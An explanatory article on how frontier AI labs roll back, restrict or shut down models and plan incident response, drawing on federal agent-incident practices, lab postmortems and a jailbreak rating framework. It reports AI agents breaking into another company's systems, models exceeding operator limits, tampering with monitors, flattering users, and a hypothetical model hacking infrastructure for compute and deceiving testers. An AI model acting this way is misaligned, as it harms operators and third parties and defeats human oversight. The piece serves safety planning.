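# Rollback and incident-response plans at frontier AI labs, and how safety scorecards rate them

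## What rollback and incident response mean for an AI model

A rollback replaces the current version of an AI model with an earlier one everywhere the company serves the model. It is one tool of incident response, the organised work of detecting, containing, repairing and reporting a harmful event. Both terms come from the software industry. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, need rollback and incident response because a model can turn out to be faulty or dangerous after release. The developer must then return to an older version, restrict the model or switch it off, and afterwards repair the damage and tell the people affected.

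How well a lab handles an incident depends partly on how much it planned beforehand. In its advice on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety classifier, a program that screens a model's output, can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. A team that hasn't settled who has the authority to switch the model off will lose hours finding out.

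### What a company puts into service

The core of a model is its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that turn input text into output text. Users never interact with the weights alone, because a company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), filters that screen requests and answers, and permissions for the tools the model may use, such as a web browser. Other software routes each request to one of many machines and selects the model version that will answer it. Deploying a model means running this whole system for someone to use. A safeguard is any measure around the model that limits harmful use or behaviour, such as a filter or an access rule.

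Any of these parts can go wrong while the weights stay the same. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. Restoring older weights would not have fixed these problems. To restore last month's behaviour, a lab therefore needs a record of last month's prompt, filters and settings as well as a copy of the weights.

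### Who can stop a model

Whoever runs the machines a model is on has the power to stop it. The lab runs them for its own app, so it can move every user to another version or close the service, and users have no say.

Other firms build products on the same models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the lab's machines. The lab can still cut off one customer or all of them. A customer can disconnect its own product from the model but can't control anyone else's use. A shutdown is more disruptive here, because the customers' products may stop working too. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for responding to incidents with released models. It warns that in some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths, and it advises labs to agree on fallbacks with customers in advance.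 It notes that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, before much other software depended on either. Where a partner company holds a copy of the weights, the lab may also need that partner's cooperation.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. Only the lab can stop the model there, and outsiders may not know that it is running. The harm need not stay inside. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. (An agent is a model with tools and supporting software that let it carry out a task by taking actions on its own.)

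Nobody can shut down an open-weight model everywhere, because anyone can download its parameters and run them on their own machines. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because the restrictions they propose would be "largely unenforceable", and Neilon (2024), in *From Crisis to Control*, likewise finds few options once weights are public. A leak has the same effect as publication, and it can also hurt other labs. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, people use a leaked model to devise attacks on the filters around a rival company's model, and the rival has to withdraw its product.

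### Prevention, response and cleanup

Suppose a lab updates the model in its chat app. The new version is friendlier, and it also tends to approve when a user proposes doubling the dose of a medicine.

Prevention is what the lab does before release or use to stop an incident from happening. The lab asks the new version hundreds of questions about medicines, adds a filter for dosage advice, and gives the update to one user in a hundred before everyone else gets it. If one of the test questions exposes the fault, the lab fixes it without the public ever hearing of it.

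Suppose a pharmacist sends a lab a screenshot of an alarming answer a few days after the release of a model update. Incident response begins. An engineer on duty reproduces the answer, finds others like it, and calls the manager who can authorise a rollback. The lab sends all traffic back to the previous version and alerts the firms that use the update through the API.

New users are now safe, but some earlier ones have read the bad advice and may be acting on it. Cleanup deals with harm that has already occurred, and a lab can do it badly even if it rolls back within the hour. The lab looks for the affected conversations and warns the people who had them. It also works out why its tests missed the fault, repairs the update and adds the missing questions to the tests.

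Official guides divide the same sequence a little differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American cybersecurity guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which uses six headings. "Govern", "identify" and "protect" cover preventing and preparing for incidents, while "detect", "respond" and "recover" cover handling them (ExecutiveGov, 2025). In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, applied this approach to AI agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which has five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes this guide as the first government effort to advise designers and deployers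 on the risks of AI agents.

The agencies use "prepare" to cover both preventing incidents and planning the response to them. They recommend limiting an agent's access to networks, which can prevent an incident. They also recommend drills and a mechanism for terminating agents quickly, which can shorten an incident but don't prevent one. A lab may test its models thoroughly before release and still have no way to terminate agents quickly, so good testing is poor evidence that it has planned its response.

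O'Brien and colleagues argue that AI labs need plans for responding to failures because testing before release cannot catch every problem, though they accept that safety engineers are right to put designing out hazards first. Some faults appear only when a model interacts with other systems or with inventive attackers, and some harms take a long time to develop. A sufficiently deceptive model might behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Developers and users also keep extending what a released model can do, for example by connecting it to new tools, so the system in use comes to differ from the one the lab tested. These limits don't settle how a lab should divide its effort between prevention and response, but they make relying on prevention alone hard to defend. Researchers have been slow to act on this point. *AIR*, a paper proposing an incident-response system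 for AI agents, describes current safety mechanisms for agents as focused "almost exclusively" on preventing failures.

Labs publish part of their planning in safety frameworks, policies that set out which risks a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The shared elements it identifies are mostly preventive, and include capability levels that call for new protections, security for model weights, safeguards on use, and conditions for halting a deployment.

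A scorecard is a published comparison in which an outside body, such as the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI or Guidelight, grades AI companies on their safety practices. Graders can judge only what they can find out, so a low grade may mean that a lab has no plan or that it has not disclosed it. In 2024 Neilon found no clear and detailed plan for incidents after release in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and he cited SaferAI's rating of all three as "weak" on risk mitigation.

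### Faulty updates, misuse and control incidents

A rollback best suits a faulty update, since the previous version did not have the fault. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had led the model to flatter its users. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), classes such sycophancy as a malfunction, along with hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact.

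In a case of misuse, people use a working model to do harm. Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state that runs cyberattacks through many accounts with one AI provider. The previous version of the model may be just as useful to the attackers, so the lab has to block the accounts or limit what they can do. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that raises the number of requests customers may send per hour. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and journalists discover that opposition forces are using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company responds without changing the model. It restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers such as emergency services, and lifts the limit again months later, once it has identified the culprits and added further restrictions.

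A control incident is an event in which an AI agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits. The definition comes from NIST, NSA and CISA, which use the term "super intelligence" for AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that this is the Trump administration's term. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident has the AI system as its source, and the harm may have nothing to do with computer security. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and the movement of physical machinery. They define a near-miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but stopped short of one.

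The agencies leave out actions induced by an attacker, for instance through prompt injection, which means planting text that an agent takes for an instruction. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. He is right from the victim's point of view, since the damage is the same whoever prompted it, but the distinction is still useful to the lab. A hijacked agent points to weak defences against outsiders, while an agent that exceeded its task unprompted raises doubts about the model and every other agent that runs on it.

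Rolling back a model does little about agents that are already running. Someone has to terminate them and revoke their passwords and keys. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many connected services.

Raunak and Cihon put attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of weights, in a separate category. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to cover those attacks in an update to its cybersecurity guide and is considering a separate part for misuse and malfunction.

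### Why a model is harder to restore than ordinary software

When a company ships a bad version of an ordinary program, it often finds out quickly. The program crashes or pages fail to load, and the company sees the error count rise. It then reinstalls the previous version, which it has kept, and the count falls.

A faulty model can return fluent text at the usual speed without producing an error, because the fault is in what the text says. The fault may appear in only a small share of conversations. If it appears in one in a thousand, a test of 1,000 independent conversations has about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of missing it entirely, and a test of 3,000 still has about a 5% chance. A service that handles a million conversations a day would produce about a thousand bad ones daily. These odds assume that a checker recognises a bad answer on sight, which is often the harder part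 of testing.

Anthropic has twice described this problem in its own service. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted the complication that Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, each needing its own adjustments. One of the bugs affected only Google's chips. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to see.

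The Claude Code faults of 2026 got past a longer list of checks. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Weeks of internal testing had revealed no problem with the line in the system prompt. After the complaints, a broader set of evaluations was run, and one showed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were also using different builds of the product from the public. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback.

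Users did much of the detecting. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. InfoQ cautions that Anthropic's account does not verify all her claims. The changes stayed in service for 34, 15 and 4 days. Anthropic removed the prompt line as soon as it had the evaluation result, so at least in that case, the delay came from finding the fault. With the lower reasoning default, the delay came from deciding to reverse it. Anthropic had chosen the setting deliberately and first tried to make the alternative easier to find.

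Specialists disagree about how much of conventional incident response applies to AI. Microsoft holds that most of the fundamentals still apply, including containing the incident first and communicating openly. NIST's report on its May workshop, quoted by MeriTalk, warns that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. The evidence from Anthropic suggests both can be right, because teams can follow the same steps in the same order but can't assume they will soon know they have an incident. Faults are also harder to reproduce because, as the workshop's participants noted, an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions. There is still no settled way to monitor AI systems after release, and NIST (2026), drawing on three workshops and a literature review, records repeated calls for guidance.

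## How a released model is rolled back, restricted or withdrawn

A lab can return to an earlier version of a model only if it has kept that version in working order, along with its prompt, filters and settings. In *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a review of how software development changes when part of the software is learned from data, Alenezi (2026) writes the whole combination as c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e), where k is the program code, d the data, f the rules that prepare data for the model, θ the weights, p the prompt and e the computing environment. Alenezi argues that a rollback has to restore all of c. If a lab brings back last month's weights but keeps this month's prompt, the prompt may tell the model to use a tool that the older model was not trained to use, and nobody will have tested the two together.

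### Keeping an earlier version ready

Running an old version at short notice takes more preparation than storing its files. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (2025) describes how to prepare filters for this. The platform runs several versions of each filter at once, and engineers can't alter a version once it is in service. They add each update as a new version alongside the old one, and a router directs each customer's requests to a particular version. The operator can return to an earlier version by changing the route, which takes effect immediately.

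The same arrangement is more expensive for a large model, since an idle copy occupies chips that could be serving users. A lab can compromise by keeping the old version on a few machines and converting others as needed. The rollback then takes longer, because each converted machine has to load the old weights before it can take over traffic.

### Releasing an update to a few users first

In a shadow deployment, a lab tests an update by having it answer live requests in the background while users still receive the old version's answers. The next stage is a canary release, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating the result. The rest of the service acts as the control.

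*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes how developers moved a large conversational assistant to a new system. They first replayed requests through the new system without showing anyone the output. They then gave it a small share of traffic, with an immediate return to the old system if anything went wrong, and expanded it by region and language. They kept the old system available throughout the migration. They logged each component separately so they could identify and restore only the one at fault.

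The size of the first group and the time spent watching it depend on the fault. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests exposing 5–10% of traffic and watching for 24 to 48 hours. arc42's *Canary deployment* adds that each stage must collect enough data for a sound comparison, ideally with an equally large group on the old version. It also warns against switching a user between versions mid-session.

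A canary release can still miss a fault if the lab measures the wrong thing. Before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, it gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it released the update because of the positive signals from users. A larger trial would probably have misled the company in the same way, since people often approve of flattery.

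The evidence for canary releases comes mostly from ordinary software. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal study of how well the method transfers to models whose input data keeps changing. For example, if students start asking about exams during the trial, the new version may look worse only because the questions are harder. Running both versions on the same days reduces this problem if the lab assigns users to them at random.

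### Detecting the fault and deciding

A lab can use software to monitor a released update and automatically restore the old version if quality drops. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested this on a robot-control system by planting three faulty updates in each of four runs. The software restored the previous version whenever performance fell more than 15% below the median of the previous three rounds. It raised no false alarms and caught every fault in three of the runs, but it caught none in the fourth, where the drops stayed within the 15% margin. The experiment is small and concerns robots, but the same trade-off applies to language models, because widening the margin to avoid needless rollbacks lets more mild faults through. The paper recommends also checking updates before release, since monitoring can detect a fault only after the faulty version is in use.

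O'Brien and colleagues propose requiring stronger evidence for more severe responses. Weak evidence would be enough to filter some outputs, but a shutdown would require much stronger evidence. They want some responses to be automatic because software can do damage faster than people can meet. In 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm $440 million in under an hour. People still need the power to act when the automatic triggers miss something.

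Deciding to roll back an update can be hard even after the lab has found a fault, because doing so also removes whatever the update improved. But a lab doesn't always need proof of a fault to roll back. In September 2025 Anthropic traced a fault in one model, Haiku 3.5, to a change in the code that selects each word. It could not reproduce the fault in another model, Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. This was sensible because users would hardly miss such a technical change.

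A lab can reduce the harm from a faulty model while it prepares a rollback. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt the night before it began restoring the earlier version. A prompt change is quick, but it leaves the faulty weights in use, and the lab has little time to test the new wording.

### Moving traffic back and checking the result

Before moving all users back to the old configuration, the lab should test it on the examples that exposed the fault, because it may already contain the same fault. *The AI Rollback Ritual*, a blog post on tianpan.co, suggests then sending it 10% of traffic for 30 minutes and moving the rest if the results look normal, though these figures are one engineer's rule of thumb.

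A large service returns to an earlier version in stages so that the restored version doesn't become overloaded. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o fully, which it says was to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Free users were back on the old version before paying users were, according to a post by chief executive Sam Altman quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

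Models sold through other companies' clouds can take longer to correct. In September 2025 Anthropic fixed a fault that sent some requests to the wrong machines. It began deploying the fix on September 4 and finished by September 16 on its own platform and Google's cloud, and by September 18 on Amazon's. Although this was a software repair, a rollback has to reach the same platforms.

Afterwards the lab repeats its tests on live traffic and watches whether complaints fall. It should also check other models that received the same change. Anthropic reversed its word-selection change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4. It then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same bug, and reversed the change for that model on September 12.

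A lab can rehearse all of this. arc42 recommends releasing a deliberately faulty version to see whether monitoring stops it at the first stage, and timing a practice return to the stable version. Its example target for the return is under 60 seconds, which suits an ordinary web service with the old version already running. A realistic target may be hours for a model that has to be loaded onto thousands of chips, and the lab would need a rehearsal to find out how many.

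### A worked example

In this invented example, a chat service handles 100 million conversations a day. A faulty update reaches every user at once and harms 0.1% of conversations, or 100,000 a day. The lab takes 48 hours to detect the fault, 12 to decide what to do and 24 to roll back.

| Stage | Hours | Harmed conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detecting the fault | 48 | 200,000 |
| Deciding | 12 | 50,000 |
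| Rolling back | 24 | 100,000 |
| Total | 84 | 350,000 |

The calculation assumes that traffic and the rate of harm stay constant, and that everyone remains on the faulty version until the rollback ends. If the lab instead moved users back at a steady pace over the 24 hours, the last stage would harm about 50,000 conversations and the total would be 300,000.

Each hour of delay adds about 4,200 harmed conversations, whichever stage it occurs in. Halving the rollback time to 12 hours, the standard in the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies, would prevent 50,000 of them, as would deciding instantly. Halving the detection time would prevent 100,000, as would an instantaneous rollback. The lab in this example therefore loses the most time to detection. A lab that spots faults within an hour but needs three days to restore an old version would gain more from speeding up rollback.

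A quick patch can also reduce harm during a rollback. If a new system prompt prevented half of the harm from the moment of the decision, 50,000 conversations would be harmed during the 24-hour rollback instead of 100,000. The patch would prevent as much harm as halving the rollback time, and it would need no spare machines.

Exposing fewer people to the faulty update reduces the harm most. If the lab catches the fault while the update reaches only 5% of traffic, and every stage takes as long as before, the number of harmed conversations falls from 350,000 to 17,500. At 5% of traffic, the faulty version would have to stay in service for 70 days to harm 350,000 conversations.

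That figure may be optimistic, because a fault is harder to notice among fewer users. If 1% of conversations normally lead to a complaint, and only one in ten of the harmed users complains, the update raises the complaint rate from 1% to 1.01%. For this difference to be three times its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance), the lab needs about 18 million conversations on each version. At 5 million a day, the trial group takes more than three and a half days to produce them. The total would then be about 25,000, still far below 350,000. An automated check for the specific fault, such as dangerous advice about medicines, could find it much sooner, but only if the lab had thought of that fault beforehand.

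The example counts every harmed conversation equally. One person taking a dangerous dose of a drug on the model's advice is worse than a thousand people getting bad restaurant tips, so a lab also needs to know how serious a fault is before it decides how fast to act.

### Where rollback fails

A rollback doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault. Anthropic's word-selection bug shows how a fault can be hidden in older software. In August 2025 its engineers removed a workaround they had added the previous December, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had also been masking a deeper bug, which then began to affect users. Restoring the old code would only hide that bug again, so Anthropic also replaced the faulty method of selecting words.

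Rolling back an update may restore a fault that the update had reduced. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version makes more factual errors than the one released three weeks earlier, on all six measures OpenAI used. Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. Rolling back would reduce the errors but return users to the more flattering model.

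A lab can try to avoid such a trade-off by sending only the riskiest requests to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested this with pairs of older and newer models, rerouting the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to suffer from the update. The old model corrected some of the new model's errors but also got some requests wrong that the new model would have got right. The paper compares two ways of choosing the requests for three of the updates, and only one of those updates showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The best way of choosing them also varied between updates. A partial rollback therefore needs its own testing, which a lab may not have time for in an emergency.

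Older versions can also have weaker safeguards. If attackers have found a way past last month's filters, restoring last month's full configuration lets that attack work again. The lab may have to combine the old weights with the current filters, although Alenezi favors restoring everything together because such mixtures can behave unexpectedly. OpenAI would not face this choice with the two Luna versions, which use the same safeguards. Even a version with no known fault can become unsuitable as its knowledge and tests go out of date.

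Sometimes the earlier version is no longer available. A lab that has retired a model may still have the weights but have deleted the prompt or changed the software that ran it. Rebuilding that environment during an incident would add to the hours in the worked example. The lab can avoid this by keeping the previous version in service until the new one has proved reliable, though it then has to run both.

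A rollback can disrupt customers who have come to depend on the new version. A specialist quoted by LeadDev points out that developers and companies build workflows on AI tools, so a change in a model's behaviour affects their own systems. For example, if the new version accepts longer documents than the old one, products that send long documents will fail when the lab restores the old one. Some customers choose a fixed, dated version to avoid such surprises. If that version is faulty, the lab has to move them separately or persuade them to move.

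Rolling back a model does not undo what an agent has already done, such as sending a payment, deleting files or, in July 2026, breaking into Hugging Face. Someone has to trace the agent's actions and reverse those that can be reversed.

A developer cannot roll back copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues think the companies that rent out computing power could partly remedy this. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of hardware, and most large services run on a few providers' clouds. A provider could help identify who is running a dangerous model and switch it off. This would stop a large public service more easily than a small group using its own machines.

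### Restricting a model

A lab can limit the current version of a model when no earlier version is suitable or when only some uses are dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues describe five groups of measures, which they call "deployment corrections".

| Group | Examples | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block a person or group, or admit only an approved list | Harmless users may lose access, and people who reach the model through another firm's product are hard to identify |
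| Limits on volume | Cap the number of requests, users or products built on the model | Legitimate heavy users have to slow down or stop |
| Limits on capability | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, stop customers from retraining it, limit autonomous actions | Products that need the removed function break |
| Limits on purpose | Ban high-stakes uses, offer narrower versions, cut off tools such as web browsing | The lab has to find out who its customers are and what they do |
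| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut the power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Every product that depends on the model loses it |

The paper discusses the downsides of shutdown in detail but those of the milder measures only briefly. The downsides the table lists for harmless users and heavy users follow from how the measures work.

In this scheme, rollback is a fallback that a lab can combine with a restriction, rather than a separate entry. In one of the paper's examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Safety-critical customers on an approved list keep the current model, while everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the lab has fixed the problem. This keeps essential services running, but it relies on the list being secure. In the paper's hypothetical case of a leaked model, the company decides not to keep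 its approved customers connected, because attackers could take over their accounts.

The graded scheme's main advantage is that it lets a lab act early on incomplete evidence. If engineers can only leave a model running or switch it off for everyone, they have a strong reason to wait. Under the graded scheme, they can lower a limit on requests within minutes and restore it if the alarm was false. One risk is that a lab might keep adding filters to a model it ought to withdraw.

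### Emergency shutdown

Nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts all have emergency shutdowns, because continued operation after a failure can be catastrophic. O'Brien and colleagues expect AI companies to need them for dangerous model behaviour, catastrophic misuse, or severe social or economic effects. They also expect companies to hesitate, because a shutdown may drive customers to competitors and a cautious company can fall behind a less cautious one. The paper therefore suggests regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives to make shutting down easier. Transformer reported in July 2026, in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, that two members of the US Congress had introduced a bill that would let the government suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

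In the paper's most detailed example of a shutdown, which is hypothetical, a user asks a model with internet access to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model hacks into the system that carries other customers' requests and replaces some of them with pieces of its own task. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of requests receive unrelated answers, and the share rises to about 30% over the next hour.

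An automatic trigger can respond late when software is the main user of a model. In an invented example, a limit cuts off most customers when users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. Only about a tenth of the strange answers reach a person who could mark them, and software handles the rest. If the limit is measured against all answers and 15% of them are strange, users could mark at most 1.5% as unsatisfactory, so the limit would take effect only once the share of strange answers had doubled.

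A small group of essential customers stays connected and keeps getting strange answers. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone hacked the service, but it doesn't yet know the model is responsible. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader checks the written instructions, decides that the scale of the problem and its unknown cause justify acting alone, and shuts the model down completely.

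The company later discovers what the model did and keeps it offline. It also refuses to restore an earlier version until it has tested whether the older models would behave the same way. Going back to the previous version is the natural response to a faulty update, but a tendency to deceive or seek power might have been present for several generations without anyone noticing. The paper therefore allows a company to withdraw earlier versions along with the current one when it can't tell whether going back would solve the problem.

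## What a written incident-response plan contains

An incident-response plan records decisions that a lab makes before an incident, while it has time to think them through. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, written instructions allowed the leader of the security team to shut the model down at five in the morning without waking the chief executive.

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists nine topics that an incident-response policy should address. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Four topics concern people: who takes part in a response, who makes the decisions, who is accountable for the result, and who revises the policy. The other five are ranking incidents, reproducing and verifying them, deciding whether to watch an attack or stop it, recording who has handled the evidence, and communicating with others.

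Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a "short-term containment plan" before deployment. Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and this plan sets out what to do with the system in the meantime. Her term covers any kind of failure, whereas Guidelight's scorecard uses "containment plan" only for procedures to deal with a model that works against its operator's control.

### The ten federal practices

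On October 16, 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published a guide with ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while a company is training or evaluating AI agents. The agencies divide the practices into five stages, according to the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Limits what agents can reach, builds ways to stop them quickly, and gets staff ready to respond |
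| Detect | 3–4 | Defines what each agent may do, watches for departures from it, and protects the monitoring from interference |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserves evidence and shuts down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7 | Verifies and strengthens containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8–10 | Works with affected parties, notifies the government and informs the public |

Little of this is new to security teams. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies drew on NIST's existing cybersecurity guide and its experience running secure tests of frontier models. The Russian article *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) describes the result as a checklist of existing methods.

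The practices deal with control incidents, in which agents breach their operator's limits without being told to. The agencies also count implicit limits, which is sensible because nobody can list every forbidden action in advance. If a lab asks an agent to fix a bug and the agent emails a stranger for help, it may have breached an unwritten limit. A near-miss might involve an agent in a supposedly offline test that finds a live internet connection but runs out of time before using it.

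The agencies wrote the practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The practices particularly concern unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA. For companies running released products, the document says only that the practices "may also apply to deployers", as TechRadar notes.

Much of the advice carries over to released models. A lab still needs a way to shut the model down, evidence to investigate, a list of people to notify and checks before a restart. Other parts need adapting. Pausing every similar agent during a test delays some of the lab's research, but after release a pause could interrupt work for thousands of customers, who also control many of the accounts the agents use. The advice on resuming a training run doesn't apply to a finished model.

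### Triggers and severity levels

A trigger is an event or measurement that a lab has agreed to treat as a possible incident. In the four-stage plan Neilon describes, teams first work out how a model could cause harm, then choose triggers to match, such as unusual patterns of use or outside reports of misuse.

Without agreed triggers, each engineer has to decide what is worth raising. If an agent in a test on a Sunday contacts an unknown server on the internet, one engineer might call it an incident, while another might add it to Monday's list of bugs.

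The federal practices call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failures of control, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering, according to The Vanguard USA. A lab could easily overlook a monitor's failure, because a broken monitor reports no harm. Engineers would naturally let the agents keep running while they repaired it, leaving the agents unobserved even though one of them might have caused the failure.

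Severity levels determine how fast people respond and whom they involve. Neilon recommends ranking incidents by potential impact and urgency. A lab might leave incidents at the lowest level until the next working day and wake its executives for those at the highest.

A lab without such levels can overreact as well as underreact. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that an organisation that doesn't understand how far an incident reaches may suspend its whole system unnecessarily. Disputes over severity can also delay repairs. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that when outsiders report jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), labs listen but contest how serious the finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before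 release, so even well-connected testers have this trouble.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In November 2026 it published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, meant to give companies a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* likens it to CVSS, a widely used scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The framework has four components, each rated from 0 to 3.

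| Component | A rating of 0 | A rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gains nothing over existing models and tools | The model is about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
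| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Gain and scope measure how serious the jailbreak is, and the two kinds of ease measure how likely people are to use it. The four measures together produce an overall rating from low to critical.

Suppose someone posts a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic until the site stops working. Any novice can copy the post and launch the attack, so the jailbreak scores 3 for both discovery and deployment. But criminals already sell such attacks, and if the model's version is no better than theirs, the capability gain is 0. The Forum treats gain as the most important component and uses it to limit the effect of the others, so this jailbreak would not count as serious however easy it was to use. The lab would still have to handle it under its ordinary policies.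 The rating would be higher if the model could produce a stronger attack than those on sale.

The framework rates a jailbreak against the other tools available at the time, so the rating can fall as those tools improve. A lab that ties its repair deadlines to these ratings therefore needs to say when it will repeat the assessment.

The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Anthropic published an early draft of its own severity scale in July, when it brought back Claude Fable 5. Tom's Hardware found the draft and the framework strikingly similar but could not confirm that one led to the other.

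Even a finished framework would cover only part of what a response plan needs, because it rates the jailbreak technique rather than the damage. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data. A low-rated jailbreak could still cause a serious incident if someone used it on an agent with access to customer records. The framework also can't rate a control incident in which nobody used a jailbreak, so a lab needs a separate scale for incidents.

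### Who is on call and who may order a shutdown

A plan has to name the person on duty at every hour, a substitute, and the time within which one of them must answer, because an alert doesn't help if nobody sees it in time. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes an attack in which automated probing blends into a company's own automation for three days. On the fourth day, the attacker gets in and starts many attacks in parallel. The company's software detects them but never pages anyone.

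Some decisions can't wait even for that person, so the agencies recommend shutting down affected runs automatically and pausing similar agents. The plan has to specify which agents count as similar. If the definition is too narrow, another copy of the same model may continue the same behaviour, and if it is too broad, one false alarm could halt all of the lab's research.

For everything else, a person needs explicit permission to act. The agencies want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before anyone starts or resumes a training run, evaluation or deployment. A lab can reasonably require much less before someone stops one. Halting a test unnecessarily on a Sunday night loses the lab a few hours of computing, but if the engineer on duty has to find an executive first, the agent may reach another company's systems.

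The decision is harder with a released model, since customers may depend on it for essential work. A lab might let the engineer on duty impose limits alone but require a second person's agreement for a complete shutdown. The plan should also cover what happens if that second person doesn't answer, so that the engineer doesn't have to choose between breaking the rules and letting the incident continue.

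The plan also needs to settle in advance Brennen's choice between watching and stopping an attack. Investigators may learn more about an agent's methods if they let it continue, and a sudden stop might leave its accomplices undiscovered. But the longer the agent continues, the more damage it can do. The case for watching is strongest while the agent is still inside a sealed test, and very weak once it has reached someone else's computers.

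### Withdrawing an agent's access

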